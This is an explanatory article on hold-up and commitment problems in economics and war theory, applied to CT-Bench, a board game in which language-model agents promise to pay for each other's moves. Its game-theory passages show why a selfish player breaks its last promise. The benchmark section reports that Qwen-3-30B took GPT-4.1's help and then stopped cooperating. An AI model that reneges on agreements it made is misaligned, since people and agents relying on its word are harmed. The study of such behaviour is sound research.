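# Hold-up and broken agreements between agents that share a bottleneck

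## What are hold-up and commitment failure?

Hold-up, a problem in economics and game theory, occurs when one party makes a sacrifice that benefits it only if another party later cooperates, and the other party then exploits that position or refuses to cooperate. It belongs to a wider class, the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to act later. Economists studied hold-up in the 1970s to explain why a firm might prefer owning its supplier to buying from it. Political scientists later used commitment problems to explain wars, and AI researchers have since applied the idea to artificial agents. In CT-Bench, a board game that Wyse and colleagues published in July 2026, language-model agents face the problem on a shared path.

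### Help that comes at different times

Two farmers have fields that ripen a week apart. Each can harvest more of the crop with the other's help, but helping takes a week of hard work. One of them is moving away after the harvest, so they will not be able to help each other next year.

The farmers are playing a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both farmers would rather help each other than harvest alone, but each would most like to receive help and give none. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such games in the broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict, and points out that pure conflict is rare among the possible games. The farmers' game is also sequential, which means that the players move in turn and the later mover sees what the earlier one did. The farmer with the late field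 helps first, and a week later the farmer with the early field decides whether to help in return. A player's outside option is what it can get without the other's cooperation, which for each farmer is the crop he can bring in alone.

The early farmer will promise to come back on Monday. Game theorists call this promise cheap talk if the farmer loses nothing by making it or by staying at home on Monday.

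Game theorists predict the outcome by backward induction. They solve the game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player chooses what is best for itself at every step. At the last move, the early farmer already has his crop in the barn, and a week in the other field would only tire him, so he stays at home. The late farmer foresees that he would get nothing in return for his own week of help, so he stays at home too. Both end up with their outside options.

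This outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that the players never reach. For instance, the early farmer never has to decide whether to return a favour, but his strategy is to stay at home if he receives one, so the late farmer doesn't help him. This assumes that players care only about their own payoff and expect the same of each other, though many real farmers would return the favour.

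### A supplier with one buyer

Hold-up adds an investment to the story. A supplier makes a unit that only one buyer can use. As it stands, the unit is worth 10 to the buyer. For a cost of 8 the supplier can adapt it to the buyer's needs, and then it is worth 22. Adapting adds 12 of value for a cost of 8, a net gain of 4. (Experimenters have used the same numbers.)

The two settle the price only after the supplier has decided whether to adapt. Suppose the buyer then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. By then the supplier has already either spent the 8 or kept it. Nobody else wants the unit, so the supplier does better to accept any price above zero than to keep it, and the buyer offers almost nothing. A supplier who adapted loses about 8, while one who did not roughly breaks even. A supplier who foresees this does not adapt. The pair then produce 10 of value instead of 22 − 8 = 14,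 so their combined gain is 4 lower.

The buyer also loses from this. If it could commit in advance to a price for the adapted unit, any price between 8 and 12 would leave both better off. At a price of 10, the supplier would clear 2 and the buyer would keep 12, compared with roughly 0 and 10 without the adaptation. But once the supplier has done the work, the buyer would prefer to pay nothing, even if it would gladly have agreed to 10 beforehand.

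The result does not depend on the buyer having all the bargaining power. If the two always split the value of the unit equally, the supplier would receive 5 for the plain unit and 11 for the adapted one. Adapting would cost it 8 and bring in only 6 more, so it would still refuse. It would adapt only if it kept more than two thirds of the added value.

A good outside option can save the investment. In the University of Chicago lecture slides *Commitment Problems*, a producer pays a cost c to make something that a buyer values at α and that the producer can use alone at a lower value β. The buyer offers β, the lowest price the producer will accept. The two would gain together whenever α exceeds c, but the producer goes ahead only if β is at least c, so projects that cost between β and α don't happen.

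### What the economists added

Oliver Williamson, in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), drew attention to opportunism after parties sign a contract, when a party has few others left to deal with. A year later, Victor Goldberg used the term "hold up" in an analysis of government regulation. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed how to measure the amount at risk.

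Klein and colleagues give the example of a publisher that leases a printing press, with its owner's services, for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even at that price, spending $1,500 a day to run the press and needing another $4,000 to recover what it cost. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can therefore force the price down to almost $3,500 before the owner would do better to switch. They call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that exceeds what its next-best user would pay. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, for the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000 a day.

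The publisher is exposed too, because a newspaper cannot wait while its lawyers look for another press. The press owner can suddenly allege breakdowns and ask for more money. Even a contract that a court would enforce gives limited protection, because a few days of delay already do serious damage. Fear of this may lead a publisher to pay for standby presses it would not otherwise want, and may lead both sides to avoid equipment that ties them to one partner. Klein and colleagues saw common ownership as one remedy, and noted that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses. Book publishers generally did not, since a book can wait and can be printed anywhere in the country. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later described the work as an extension of Ronald Coase's classic article on why firms exist.

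Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the argument into a formal theory of ownership in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). No contract can list every use of an asset in every circumstance, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The party whose investment matters most should therefore own the asset, even though this discourages the other party from investing.

In 1988, Hart and John Moore turned to renegotiation, in which the parties replace agreed terms with new ones after one party's cost is sunk. *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* (Kultti, 2005) presents their model to students. In the model, once a buyer and a seller have chosen to deal, neither can trade with anyone else. Each can observe what the other has invested, but neither can prove it to a court, so they cannot simply write the investment into the contract. If trade fails, the court also cannot tell whether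 the seller withheld the goods or the buyer refused them.

William Rogerson's *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (1992) then showed that hold-up need not cause any loss. Even in very complex settings, a suitable contract can lead the parties to invest efficiently under certain conditions, including that they can write complicated contracts and rule out renegotiating them. Ruling out renegotiation is hard, because a buyer and a seller who both see a better deal have good reason to replace the old one. Economists still disagree about how far contracts can solve the problem.

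### Commitment problems between states

Political scientists found the same problem in war. War is destructive, so for any war there should be a settlement that both sides would have preferred. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders fail to reach one. One answer it gives is the commitment problem, in which such settlements exist but at least one state would have an incentive to break the terms, and no higher authority can enforce them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses the term in the same way. The problem arises only when a party has an incentive to break an agreement and cannot bind itself to keep it.

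The clearest case is a state that is growing stronger. Suppose two states share the income of a territory. The winner of a war would take all of it, but fighting would permanently destroy a tenth of its value. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, and a war next year or later with probability 0.6.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the income every year.
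- If it waits, the rising state will be able to insist on at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which leaves at most 0.46.

A permanent division of 0.3 to the rising state and 0.7 to the declining one would leave both better off than war today, which gives them 0.27 and 0.63. The rising state would willingly promise this division, but from next year, keeping the promise would give it 0.24 a year less than it could then demand. Knowing this, the declining state attacks while it still can if it cares enough about the future. For states that are patient enough, Powell's general condition for such an attack is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. The condition holds here because the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.1.

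A declining state that waits, like a supplier that adapts the unit, gives up leverage it cannot get back in exchange for a promise that the other side will later have a reason to break.

### What talking cannot mend

Many deals fail for other reasons, such as one side lacking information, and these need different remedies. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew far better than Russia's how well the Japanese forces would fight. Fearon explains that they could not just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and a detailed account of how they meant to win would have made winning harder. Better information might have led Russia to compromise, but it would not help the rising and declining states above, which already agree on every number.

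Coordination failures are a different problem. In the stag hunt, each player is willing to cooperate as long as the other does, so cooperation is at risk only because each may expect the other not to cooperate. Fearon thinks that two states could easily solve this problem by talking, and Powell finds it a weak explanation of war unless someone can explain why the players would settle on the worse outcome when a better one is equally stable. Cheap talk is enough here because a player who believes the other's promise has no reason to break its own. The cases differ in whether a promise will still be worth keeping when the time comes to keep it, as it will be in the stag hunt but not for the early farmer.

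Dafoe and colleagues brought this distinction into AI research. Citing Fearon and Powell, they note that cooperation can fail even when nobody lacks information, and they list credible commitment among the capabilities that cooperative machines need, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. One of their examples is a self-driving car trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room, but only if the first commits to moving along and not staying in front of it. They also discuss the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players are better off if they cooperate, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. More communication does not help there, but the dilemma disappears if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. They add that in practice, problems of information and commitment are often intertwined.

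### A worse price, or no deal

The controlling player is the party whose resources or consent the other party, the dependent player, needs to reach its goal. A controlling player can use its position in two different ways.

One is extraction, in which it demands a better price, as the buyer does in the supplier example. If a trusting supplier adapts the unit, the buyer still takes it but pays almost nothing. The full 14 of net value is still created, with the buyer gaining 22 and the supplier losing 8. Value is lost when a supplier expects the low price and decides not to adapt the unit.

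The other is outright refusal. If the late farmer gives his week of help and the early farmer then stays at home, the two don't bargain over a price. Part of the late farmer's crop rots in the field, and nobody benefits from it.

When players care only about their own payoff, whether hold-up or commitment failure occurs depends on whether the controlling player still wants something that the dependent player can give. The buyer wants the unit, so it buys. The early farmer already has his harvest, and the agreement gives him nothing for another week's work. If the late farmer could pledge him a share of the second crop, the early farmer would have a reason to come, but he could also ask for most of what his help would save.

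## How does a shared path make one player depend on the other?

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game for studying promises between language-model agents. Two players cross the same small board, and each holds chips that the other needs for part of the way. Both may need help at the start, but one may stop needing it long before the other does.

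### The rules of CT-Bench

P-Red and P-Blue both start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green. Of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue. A player moves one tile per turn, horizontally or vertically, and uses one chip of the colour of the tile it enters. P-Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and P-Blue with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones, so neither can enter a tile of the other's colour without help.

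A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. A player that does not reach it scores 0, however many chips it holds. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that spends its own chip on each move keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. Players earn no points for beating their partner. Wyse and colleagues instruct the agents to be selfish and to cooperate only when they will strictly benefit. The game ends when both players have reached the goal, when neither has the chips to move, or after three turns in a row without a move or a trade.

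The game has two versions, which differ in how the players can help each other. Under direct trading, a player can offer to swap chips before it moves, for example two red for two blue. If the partner accepts, the chips change hands, and each player then has what it needs for those moves.

Under Pay-for-Partner, the players keep their chips and promise to pay for each other's later moves. A cover is a payment for one of the partner's moves. P-Red might promise two red covers in return for two blue ones. When P-Blue later tries to enter a red tile, P-Red receives a request to pay and can decline. The promise stays open until P-Blue has used both covers, but the rules don't penalise P-Red for breaking it.

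A promise can also fail because the partner has run out of chips. This should be rare, because the board has seven red tiles and P-Red has 14 red chips, enough for both players to enter every red tile once. Each player should also find it easy to see how much the other needs it, because it sees the whole board, both positions and both stocks of chips, and its prompt includes a best route for each player.

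### Three classes of board

There are C(14,7) = 3,432 ways to arrange seven red and seven blue tiles, and Wyse and colleagues generated all of them. For each player on each board, they listed every route to the goal that visits no tile twice and counted the chips the player would lack on each route, which they call the chip shortfall. A player's best path is the route with the smallest shortfall, or the shorter route if two tie. They then sorted the boards into three classes by the players' best paths and drew 80 boards at random from these classes.

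| Class | Who can finish alone | Outside options (P-Red, P-Blue) | Boards used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both players | 70, 70 | 20 |
| Mutually Dependent | Neither player | 0, 0 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | P-Red only | 70, 0 | 40 |

The scoring rules determine each player's outside option. On a board this small, a player with any route in its own colour also has a six-move route, so it can score 70 without help. Of the Mutually Dependent boards, Wyse and colleagues kept only those on which each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the Asymmetric boards, P-Blue needs at least one red chip, and P-Red is always the stronger player.

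### Dependence changes with position

These classes describe the board before anyone has moved. During the game, a player depends on its partner if every route from the player's current position to the goal enters at least one of the partner's tiles, which the player cannot pay for. Under Pay-for-Partner no chips change hands, so a player can start or stop depending on its partner only when the player's own piece moves.

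The following board meets the conditions for a Mutually Dependent board.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | Start | Blue | Blue | Red |
| **Row 1** | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |
| **Row 2** | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| **Row 3** | Blue | Red | Red | Goal |

Pieces cannot move diagonally, so they cannot get around a full diagonal of one colour. P-Red has to cross two blue diagonals, the two tiles next to the start and the three behind them. P-Blue has to cross two red diagonals, the two tiles next to the goal and the three in front of them. Each player is two chips short, and each agrees to use its own chips for two of the other's moves.

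Suppose the pieces advance side by side. P-Blue pays for P-Red's first two moves, which take P-Red to row 1, column 1. From there, red tiles lead to the goal, so P-Red no longer depends on P-Blue. P-Blue can pay for its own first three moves, but its fourth and fifth must both enter red tiles, so it depends on P-Red until it has made all five. Between the second and fifth moves, only P-Blue depends on the other player, although the players' needs were symmetrical at the start and the bargain was equal.

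The colours determine which tiles a player needs help with, but the order of play can reverse who depends on whom. P-Blue could make its first three moves while P-Red waits at the start. If P-Red then helps P-Blue make its next two moves before receiving any help itself, P-Blue is next to the goal and needs no more help. P-Red is still at the start and cannot make even one move alone.

### Control of the last tiles

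On some boards, both tiles next to the goal have the same colour. Wyse and colleagues call this bottleneck control, because a player without chips of that colour cannot make its second-to-last move unless the other player gives it one. The other player can enter those tiles with its own chips, so by then it may need nothing in return, and it keeps a chip worth 5 points if it refuses.

The two tiles have the same colour on 1,584 of the 3,432 boards, or about 46%. If both are red, five of the other 12 red-or-blue tiles are red, which gives C(12,5) = 792 boards. Another 792 boards have two blue tiles there. This count is calculated from the rules and is not reported by Wyse and colleagues. It covers the boards before they sorted them into classes, and the share among the 80 boards in the benchmark may differ. No Independent board can have such a bottleneck, since one player would have no route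 in its own colour.

Every route must also cross the diagonal formed by the three tiles one step further back from the goal than the last two. On 336 boards, these three tiles are all the same colour while the two next to the goal differ in colour. A player can get stuck at the three-tile diagonal just as easily, but looking only at the last two tiles misses these boards.

A player that controls the last tiles can still depend on its partner. On 252 boards, one player controls the two tiles next to the goal and the other controls all three tiles in front of them. The player with the last two tiles still needs a cover for its fourth move, when its partner needs one for the fifth. It gains the advantage only after making that move.

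A bottleneck next to the start is just as common, by the same count. If both tiles there are blue, P-Red needs P-Blue's help to move at all. On a Mutually Dependent board, P-Blue will also need red covers later, so it has a reason to help P-Red make its first move if it expects P-Red to help in return. When the bottleneck is at the last tiles, the controlling player may not need help later.

On 504 boards, one player controls the start and the other controls the goal, as in the example above. On another 240, one player controls both. An early bottleneck gives no protection on an Asymmetric board either, because P-Red never needs anything from P-Blue.

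### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, a general sociological account of power and dependence, Emerson (1962) objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one person and give way to another, so he treated power as a property of a relationship.

In his account, A's dependence on B increases with how much A wants the goals that B can help or hinder, and decreases with how easily A can reach them elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Throughout the game on the example board, both players want to finish. The power advantage shifts because P-Red gains a way to finish without P-Blue, who still needs P-Red to finish.

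Emerson also set out four changes that would restore the balance:

- The weaker party comes to want the goal less.
- The weaker party finds another source of help.
- The stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker party can provide.
- The stronger party loses its alternatives.

The first two are of little use in CT-Bench, because a player that gives up the goal scores 0 and there is no third player to ask. A finishing transfer, in which a player agrees to give its partner some points if it reaches its own goal, is an example of the third. The fourth would require P-Blue to keep P-Red waiting for a blue cover until P-Blue had crossed the red tiles.

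Emerson thought an unbalanced relationship was unstable, because using the advantage would set off changes of this kind. On the example board, keeping the agreement creates the imbalance, since each blue cover brings P-Red closer to independence without changing P-Blue's dependence. The game may then end before P-Blue can do anything about it.

In the 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi, Jaime Sichman and others studied dependence between software agents, including the difference between one-sided and two-way dependence. In *Colored Trails*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues describe the game that CT-Bench adapts and distinguish task dependence from reward dependence. A player is task dependent when it lacks chips it needs and must rely on others to supply them. It is reward dependent when its score depends on the scores of others. A designer can include either kind without the other. CT-Bench has task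 dependence, but it has reward dependence only if the players sign a contract that shares points. Without such a contract, P-Red can be essential to P-Blue's success and have no stake in it.

### Traders on every route

In a trading network, an intermediary at a bottleneck can charge for passage. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014) calls an intermediary critical if it lies on every path between the source and the destination. The paper gives the example of a tourist travelling from London to the Louvre. She can reach St Pancras station by taxi, bus or Underground, and she has a similar choice in Paris, but in the example only Eurostar runs between the two cities.

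In one model of trade through intermediaries, all the intermediaries set their prices at the same time. The good then takes the cheapest path, as long as the total price is no higher than the value of the trade. An intermediary earns its price only if the good passes through it. The model doesn't determine who gets the surplus. In some equilibria, critical intermediaries (those that lie on every possible path) take all of it. In others, non-critical intermediaries do, and in others prices are so high that no trade takes place.

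Choi and colleagues ran experiments with people and found that critical traders, those on every path, set high prices and took most of the surplus. When two traders were critical, they usually traded and split the surplus equally. Being on every path mattered more than being near the middle. In a single chain of four intermediaries, the two in the middle score higher on standard measures of centrality, but all four are critical. Both the theory and the experiments suggest that all four set the same price.

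In CT-Bench, a player with bottleneck control is critical in this sense. P-Blue can reach the goal through either of two tiles, so neither tile lies on every route. But if both tiles are red, every route needs a red chip that only P-Red can supply.

But a critical trader, like the buyer in the supplier example, gains only if the deal goes ahead, whereas P-Red, like the early farmer, gains nothing from helping once it has what it needs. The network experiments are therefore good evidence about extraction but weak evidence about outright refusal.

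The pricing result also has limits in larger networks. In *Trading in Complex Networks*, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that a trader's location was not important in determining its price. Traders raised their prices when they were on the cheapest path and lowered them when they were not. A central trader may have little power if others can bypass it, but CT-Bench has no second supplier of red chips.

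People who can choose their own connections may avoid creating bottlenecks. In *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023) studied the networks that groups of 10, 50 and 100 people formed. When only traders who lay on every path between two others could earn a brokerage fee, the stable networks consisted of interconnected cycles. Any two members of a cycle are connected by two routes around it, and no other member lies on both. This resembles Emerson's remedy of finding another source of help. CT-Bench players cannot use this remedy because the board is fixed.

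### When the helper also benefits

A player can depend completely on another without risk of hold-up if they share a goal. In the Laser Learning Environment, a grid game for teams of artificial agents, coloured lasers kill any agent of a different colour that enters them. An agent of the same colour can stand in the beam and block it so a teammate can pass safely behind. The agents must collect gems and then all reach an exit.

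Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, point out that some layouts require an agent to block a laser, which earns no direct reward. But the agents share their reward, so an agent that left a teammate behind would also lower its own return. In Gal and colleagues' terms, this game has both task dependence and reward dependence. Help can still go in only one direction, and Molinghen and colleagues label a run asymmetric if at least one agent helps another and receives no help. In CT-Bench, by contrast, "Asymmetric" describes who needs help.

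They also separate layouts that allow cooperation from layouts that require it, meaning that every winning run within a set number of steps includes at least one act of help. They trained agents with five learning algorithms and tested them on new layouts. On layouts that the agents could win without helping each other, the whole team succeeded in up to 78.8% of runs. On those that required help, it succeeded in at most 0.4%, although some individual agents still reached an exit. The agents had no conflict of interest, so they failed because they hadn't learned to work together. Likewise, a player in CT-Bench may be stuck at a bottleneck because its partner misread the board or because the two never agreed on the right covers, so being stuck is not enough to show that the partner refused for gain.

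Two agents with separate goals can also benefit from the same act of cooperation. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) analyses two travellers on a network, each trying to reach its own destination as quickly as possible. At certain points there is a task, such as opening a gate, that they can do faster together. The traveller that arrives first may wait for the other, and both then leave sooner than they would after doing the task alone.

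A traveller provably gains nothing by leaving its partner and rejoining it later if the two are on a "rational path", where travelling together between any two points is at least as fast as the quickest solo route between them. A traveller that leaves has to get to the meeting point alone, so it cannot arrive any sooner. In the equilibria that involve cooperation, the two therefore travel together for one unbroken stretch, then separate and never rejoin.

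This does not stop a traveller from leaving early. In one of their examples, travellers A and B could cooperate at four points in a row. A would like to continue to the fourth, but B does better to leave at the third. If cooperation will end at the third point, A prefers to leave at the second, and then B prefers to leave at the first. In the unique equilibrium, they cooperate only at the first point. The unravelling resembles the farmers' backward induction, although these travellers choose their whole paths in advance.

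Shedlezki and Agmon's result on rejoining does not fully cover the situation in CT-Bench. In their setting, both travellers save time at the same point, so neither has to do a favour now in return for one later. Either can also reach its destination alone, only more slowly. In CT-Bench, once P-Red has red tiles all the way to the goal, it can leave for good and has no reason to rejoin P-Blue, which then cannot finish.

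## Why would a player refuse help it has promised?

A player that keeps its promise in Pay-for-Partner gives up one chip, worth 5 points if that player finishes, while its partner can lose the whole game if the promise is broken. The example board from the previous section, repeated below with a route for each player numbered by move, shows how uneven these losses can be.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
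|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | Start | Blue (P-Blue 1) | Blue (P-Blue 2) | Red |
| **Row 1** | Blue (P-Red 1) | Blue (P-Red 2) | Blue (P-Blue 3) | Red |
| **Row 2** | Blue | Red (P-Red 3) | Red (P-Blue 4) | Red (P-Blue 5) |
| **Row 3** | Blue | Red (P-Red 4) | Red (P-Red 5) | Goal (both 6) |

P-Red needs blue covers for its moves 1 and 2. P-Blue needs red covers for its moves 4 and 5, and P-Red controls both tiles next to the goal. The players agree to exchange two blue covers for two red ones. They then advance side by side, with P-Red moving first each turn.

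Suppose both keep their promises. P-Red spends three red chips and a green one on its own route and two red chips on P-Blue's. P-Blue spends three blue chips and a green one on its own route and two blue chips on P-Red's. Each has used six of its 16 chips, so each finishes with 10 and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70.

P-Red receives both of its covers before P-Blue asks for any, so it can also take the help and give less in return. These payoffs are calculated from the rules and do not appear in the CT-Bench paper.

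| What P-Red does | P-Red's score | P-Blue's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for P-Blue's moves 4 and 5 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Pays for move 4, refuses move 5 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Refuses both | 80 | 0 | 80 |

P-Red gains 5 points by refusing the last cover, and P-Blue loses 70. The gain is small, about 7% of what P-Red would score anyway, although Wyse and colleagues describe the incentive to defect at such a bottleneck as strong. Still, the rules give P-Red no reason to provide the cover.

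### Solving the game backwards

The last decision comes when P-Blue asks P-Red to cover its fifth move. P-Red is already next to the goal and has a green chip to enter it. It will score 70 if it pays and 75 if it refuses, so it refuses. P-Blue can ask again on its next turn, because the promise stays open, but P-Red faces the same choice each time.

One move earlier, P-Blue asks for the cover for its fourth move. A purely selfish P-Red refuses this request too, because it knows it will refuse the next one, so giving the cover now would only lower its own score from 80 to 75.

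At the start, P-Red asks P-Blue for the two blue covers. If P-Blue provides them, P-Red will finish with 80 points and P-Blue will score 0. If P-Blue refuses, P-Red cannot cross the blue tiles, P-Blue will not get its red covers, and both will score 0. A player that does not finish scores 0 however many chips it holds, so P-Blue is indifferent. Backward induction is therefore consistent with either only P-Red finishing or neither player finishing.

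The tie would break if the rules made unused chips worth anything to a player that failed to finish. P-Blue would then keep its chips, and neither player would finish. The prompt also tells each agent to cooperate only if it will "strictly benefit", so an agent that followed this literally, and was certain that P-Red would refuse, would not help.

P-Blue should help even if it doubts that P-Red will keep its word. Let q be the probability that P-Red will pay for both moves. Helping gives P-Blue an expected score of 70q and refusing gives it 0, so helping is better whenever q is above 0. P-Blue risks nothing it could have kept, so it can end up stuck in front of the red tiles without having been naive. In the supplier example, by contrast, a supplier who adapts the unit and gets nothing for it is 8 worse off than one who never tried.

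The lecture slides *Commitment Problems* point out that in such problems, both sides would gain if just one of them could commit. Here that player is P-Red, but it would have to bind itself to pay for P-Blue's moves only after receiving its own covers. P-Blue would then score 70 by helping and 0 by refusing. If P-Red bound itself to pay unconditionally, P-Blue could refuse both blue covers and finish with 80 points.

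### The last favour

P-Red's advantage depends on the order of the covers as well as the position of the tiles. With the same board and promises, P-Blue has the advantage if P-Red covers P-Blue's moves 4 and 5 before receiving any help. P-Blue can then refuse both blue covers and finish with 80 points, while P-Red stays at the start and scores 0.

The players could also take turns. P-Blue covers one of P-Red's moves, P-Red covers one of P-Blue's, and then each covers one more. P-Red still refuses the last cover, so P-Blue still scores 0. However, P-Red may now have a reason to cover P-Blue's first move, because it needs P-Blue to cover another of its own moves afterwards. P-Blue's score is the same whether or not it gives that second cover, so it can give it only if P-Red has helped first. In this equilibrium the players deliver three of the four covers, and P-Red finishes with 75 points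 instead of 80.

Taking turns therefore gets P-Blue more help from P-Red, but not enough to reach the goal. If both players are purely selfish, no order of covers on this board lets both reach the goal, because one player always owes the last cover and its partner cannot finish without that cover.

If two purely self-interested players know which favour comes last, promises alone cannot secure that favour. The player who owes it has nothing left to gain, so it refuses. If the other player would give the previous favour only to receive the last one, it has no reason to give it once it expects that refusal. The same reasoning applies to each earlier favour, back to the first.

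In an example response in the CT-Bench paper, the agent decides to cover its partner's move because this "ensures they will honor their promise to cover my blue moves". That is a good reason while the agent still needs blue covers, but it fails at the last step, because P-Red no longer needs any at the final red tiles.

Game theorists often illustrate the unravelling with the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with six turns. Two players, A and B, alternate, and a shared sum starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, the player can either pass or take 75% of the sum, which ends the game and leaves the other player 25%.

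At turn n the sum is 40n, and a player who takes it gets 30n and leaves the other 10n. If the player passes and the other takes at the next turn, the player gets only 10(n + 1), which is always less than 30n. The sixth turn is the last. If B passes there, the players either get nothing or split the sum equally, depending on the version, so B does better to take. Working backwards, A should take at the first turn, getting 30 and leaving B with 10. If both had passed until the sixth turn and B had then taken, A would have received 60 and B 180.

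In the centipede game, a player who passes ends up worse off if the other takes next, so backward induction leads the first player to take on the first move. In the board game, the same reasoning reaches back to P-Blue's first decision, where P-Blue's options tie because a blue cover doesn't lower its payoff if it is not going to finish.

Wyse and colleagues saw something like both outcomes of the tie when they paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B, a weaker model, on the 20 Mutually Dependent boards. When Qwen-3-30B played P-Red and moved first, it used GPT-4.1's covers to finish and then stopped cooperating. It averaged 51.5 points, against 3.2 for GPT-4.1. When Qwen-3-30B played P-Blue, it rejected GPT-4.1's offers, and the averages fell to 8.0 for Qwen-3-30B and 0.0 for GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence for the theory because Qwen-3-30B also refused trades that would have helped it, so it may have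 acted out of habit or confusion rather than by calculating its gains.

### When refusal becomes a higher price

When P-Blue asks for its last cover, it would give up a great deal to finish, but under Pay-for-Partner it has almost nothing to offer. P-Red has only the green goal tile left to enter, so another blue cover is useless to it. P-Blue has a spare green chip and, if the rules allow green covers, could offer to cover P-Red's last move. This would save P-Red one chip, but P-Red would use one chip on the red cover, so it would at best break even.

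Suppose instead that the players could trade chips after P-Red has paid for P-Blue's fourth move. If P-Blue gives p chips for one red chip, P-Red gains 5(p − 1) points compared with refusing. It therefore gains nothing if P-Blue gives one chip and 5 points if P-Blue gives two.

P-Blue holds nine blue chips and two green ones. It must keep one green chip for the goal, so it can give P-Red up to 10 chips in the trade. If it gives p chips, P-Red scores 70 + 5p and P-Blue scores 70 − 5p. At p = 10, P-Red gets 120 points and P-Blue gets 20. P-Blue would still accept, because it would score 0 without the trade.

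Instead of refusing to help, P-Red can now demand a much larger share, but both players finish and the total stays at 140. Trading also removes P-Blue's indifference at the start of the game. Even if P-Blue expects to pay the highest price at the end, it scores 20 by helping P-Red and 0 by refusing. P-Red cannot obtain those last 20 points by selling chips, although a finishing transfer would let the players share them too.

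The benchmark provides some evidence that this difference matters. On the Asymmetric boards, where P-Red can score 70 alone, Wyse and colleagues counted how often both players beat their outside options. Without contracts, this happened in none of the Pay-for-Partner games. When the players could trade chips directly, which let P-Blue compensate P-Red immediately, it happened in 20% of games on average across the six models, and in about 40% for LLaMA Maverick and Qwen-3-235B.

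Both players could also gain under Pay-for-Partner on boards where P-Red could take a route over blue tiles. P-Red could promise one red cover in return for two blue ones, which would save it a net chip and raise its score to 75. But whichever player received its covers first could then refuse to give any. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from this risk and how much from models failing to find the deal.

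Wyse and colleagues do not say whether a player that has reached the goal can still trade or cover a partner's moves. Two details suggest, but do not prove, that it can. The game continues until both players finish, and the scoring formula counts the chips a player holds when the game ends, not when the player reaches the goal.

Whether finished players can help makes no difference in the worked game, because P-Red still has one move left when P-Blue needs its last cover. But if P-Blue fell a turn behind and finished players could not help, P-Red could strand P-Blue by hurrying to the goal, without turning down a request. P-Red would also lose the chance to sell its red chips, so it would have a reason to wait if it could trade.

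### Help that shifts the balance of power

P-Blue's problem is that its help makes P-Red independent. Disputes between states can have the same structure. Powell also discusses bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such territory strengthens its adversary, which can then demand more. Dafoe and colleagues give a smaller example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass, but one might take the space.

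A simple model from Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, shows how this relates to ordinary hold-up. A faction in power has an income of 1 this period. It can invest a share k of this, which raises next period's income from 1 to 1 + r. Whoever is in power next period takes all of it. The faction stays in power with probability p if it does not invest and p′ if it does. When it has no other way to protect its share, it invests only if

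k ≤ pr + (p′ − p)(1 + r).

Suppose that k is 0.2 and r is 0.5, so the investment is worth making for the two sides together.

- If the faction has a 0.3 chance of staying in power either way, it expects to receive only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the return. It does not invest. This is classic hold-up, because someone else will probably collect the benefit.
- If its chance is 0.5 either way, it expects 0.25 and invests.
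- If investing lowers its chance from 0.5 to 0.4, the right-hand side falls to 0.25 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.10, and it does not invest. The expected return would have covered the cost, but the loss of power outweighs it.

P-Blue's covers belong with the last of these cases. A blue chip is worth little compared with the 70 points P-Blue could gain from the bargain, but by covering P-Red's first two moves, P-Blue gives up all its power over P-Red.

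Unlike P-Blue, the declining state in the earlier example from Powell's account of war had a positive reason to strike early. It could secure 0.63 of the income by attacking, and waiting put that share at risk. P-Blue can deny P-Red its covers, but this leaves P-Blue with 0, so it is only indifferent to doing so.

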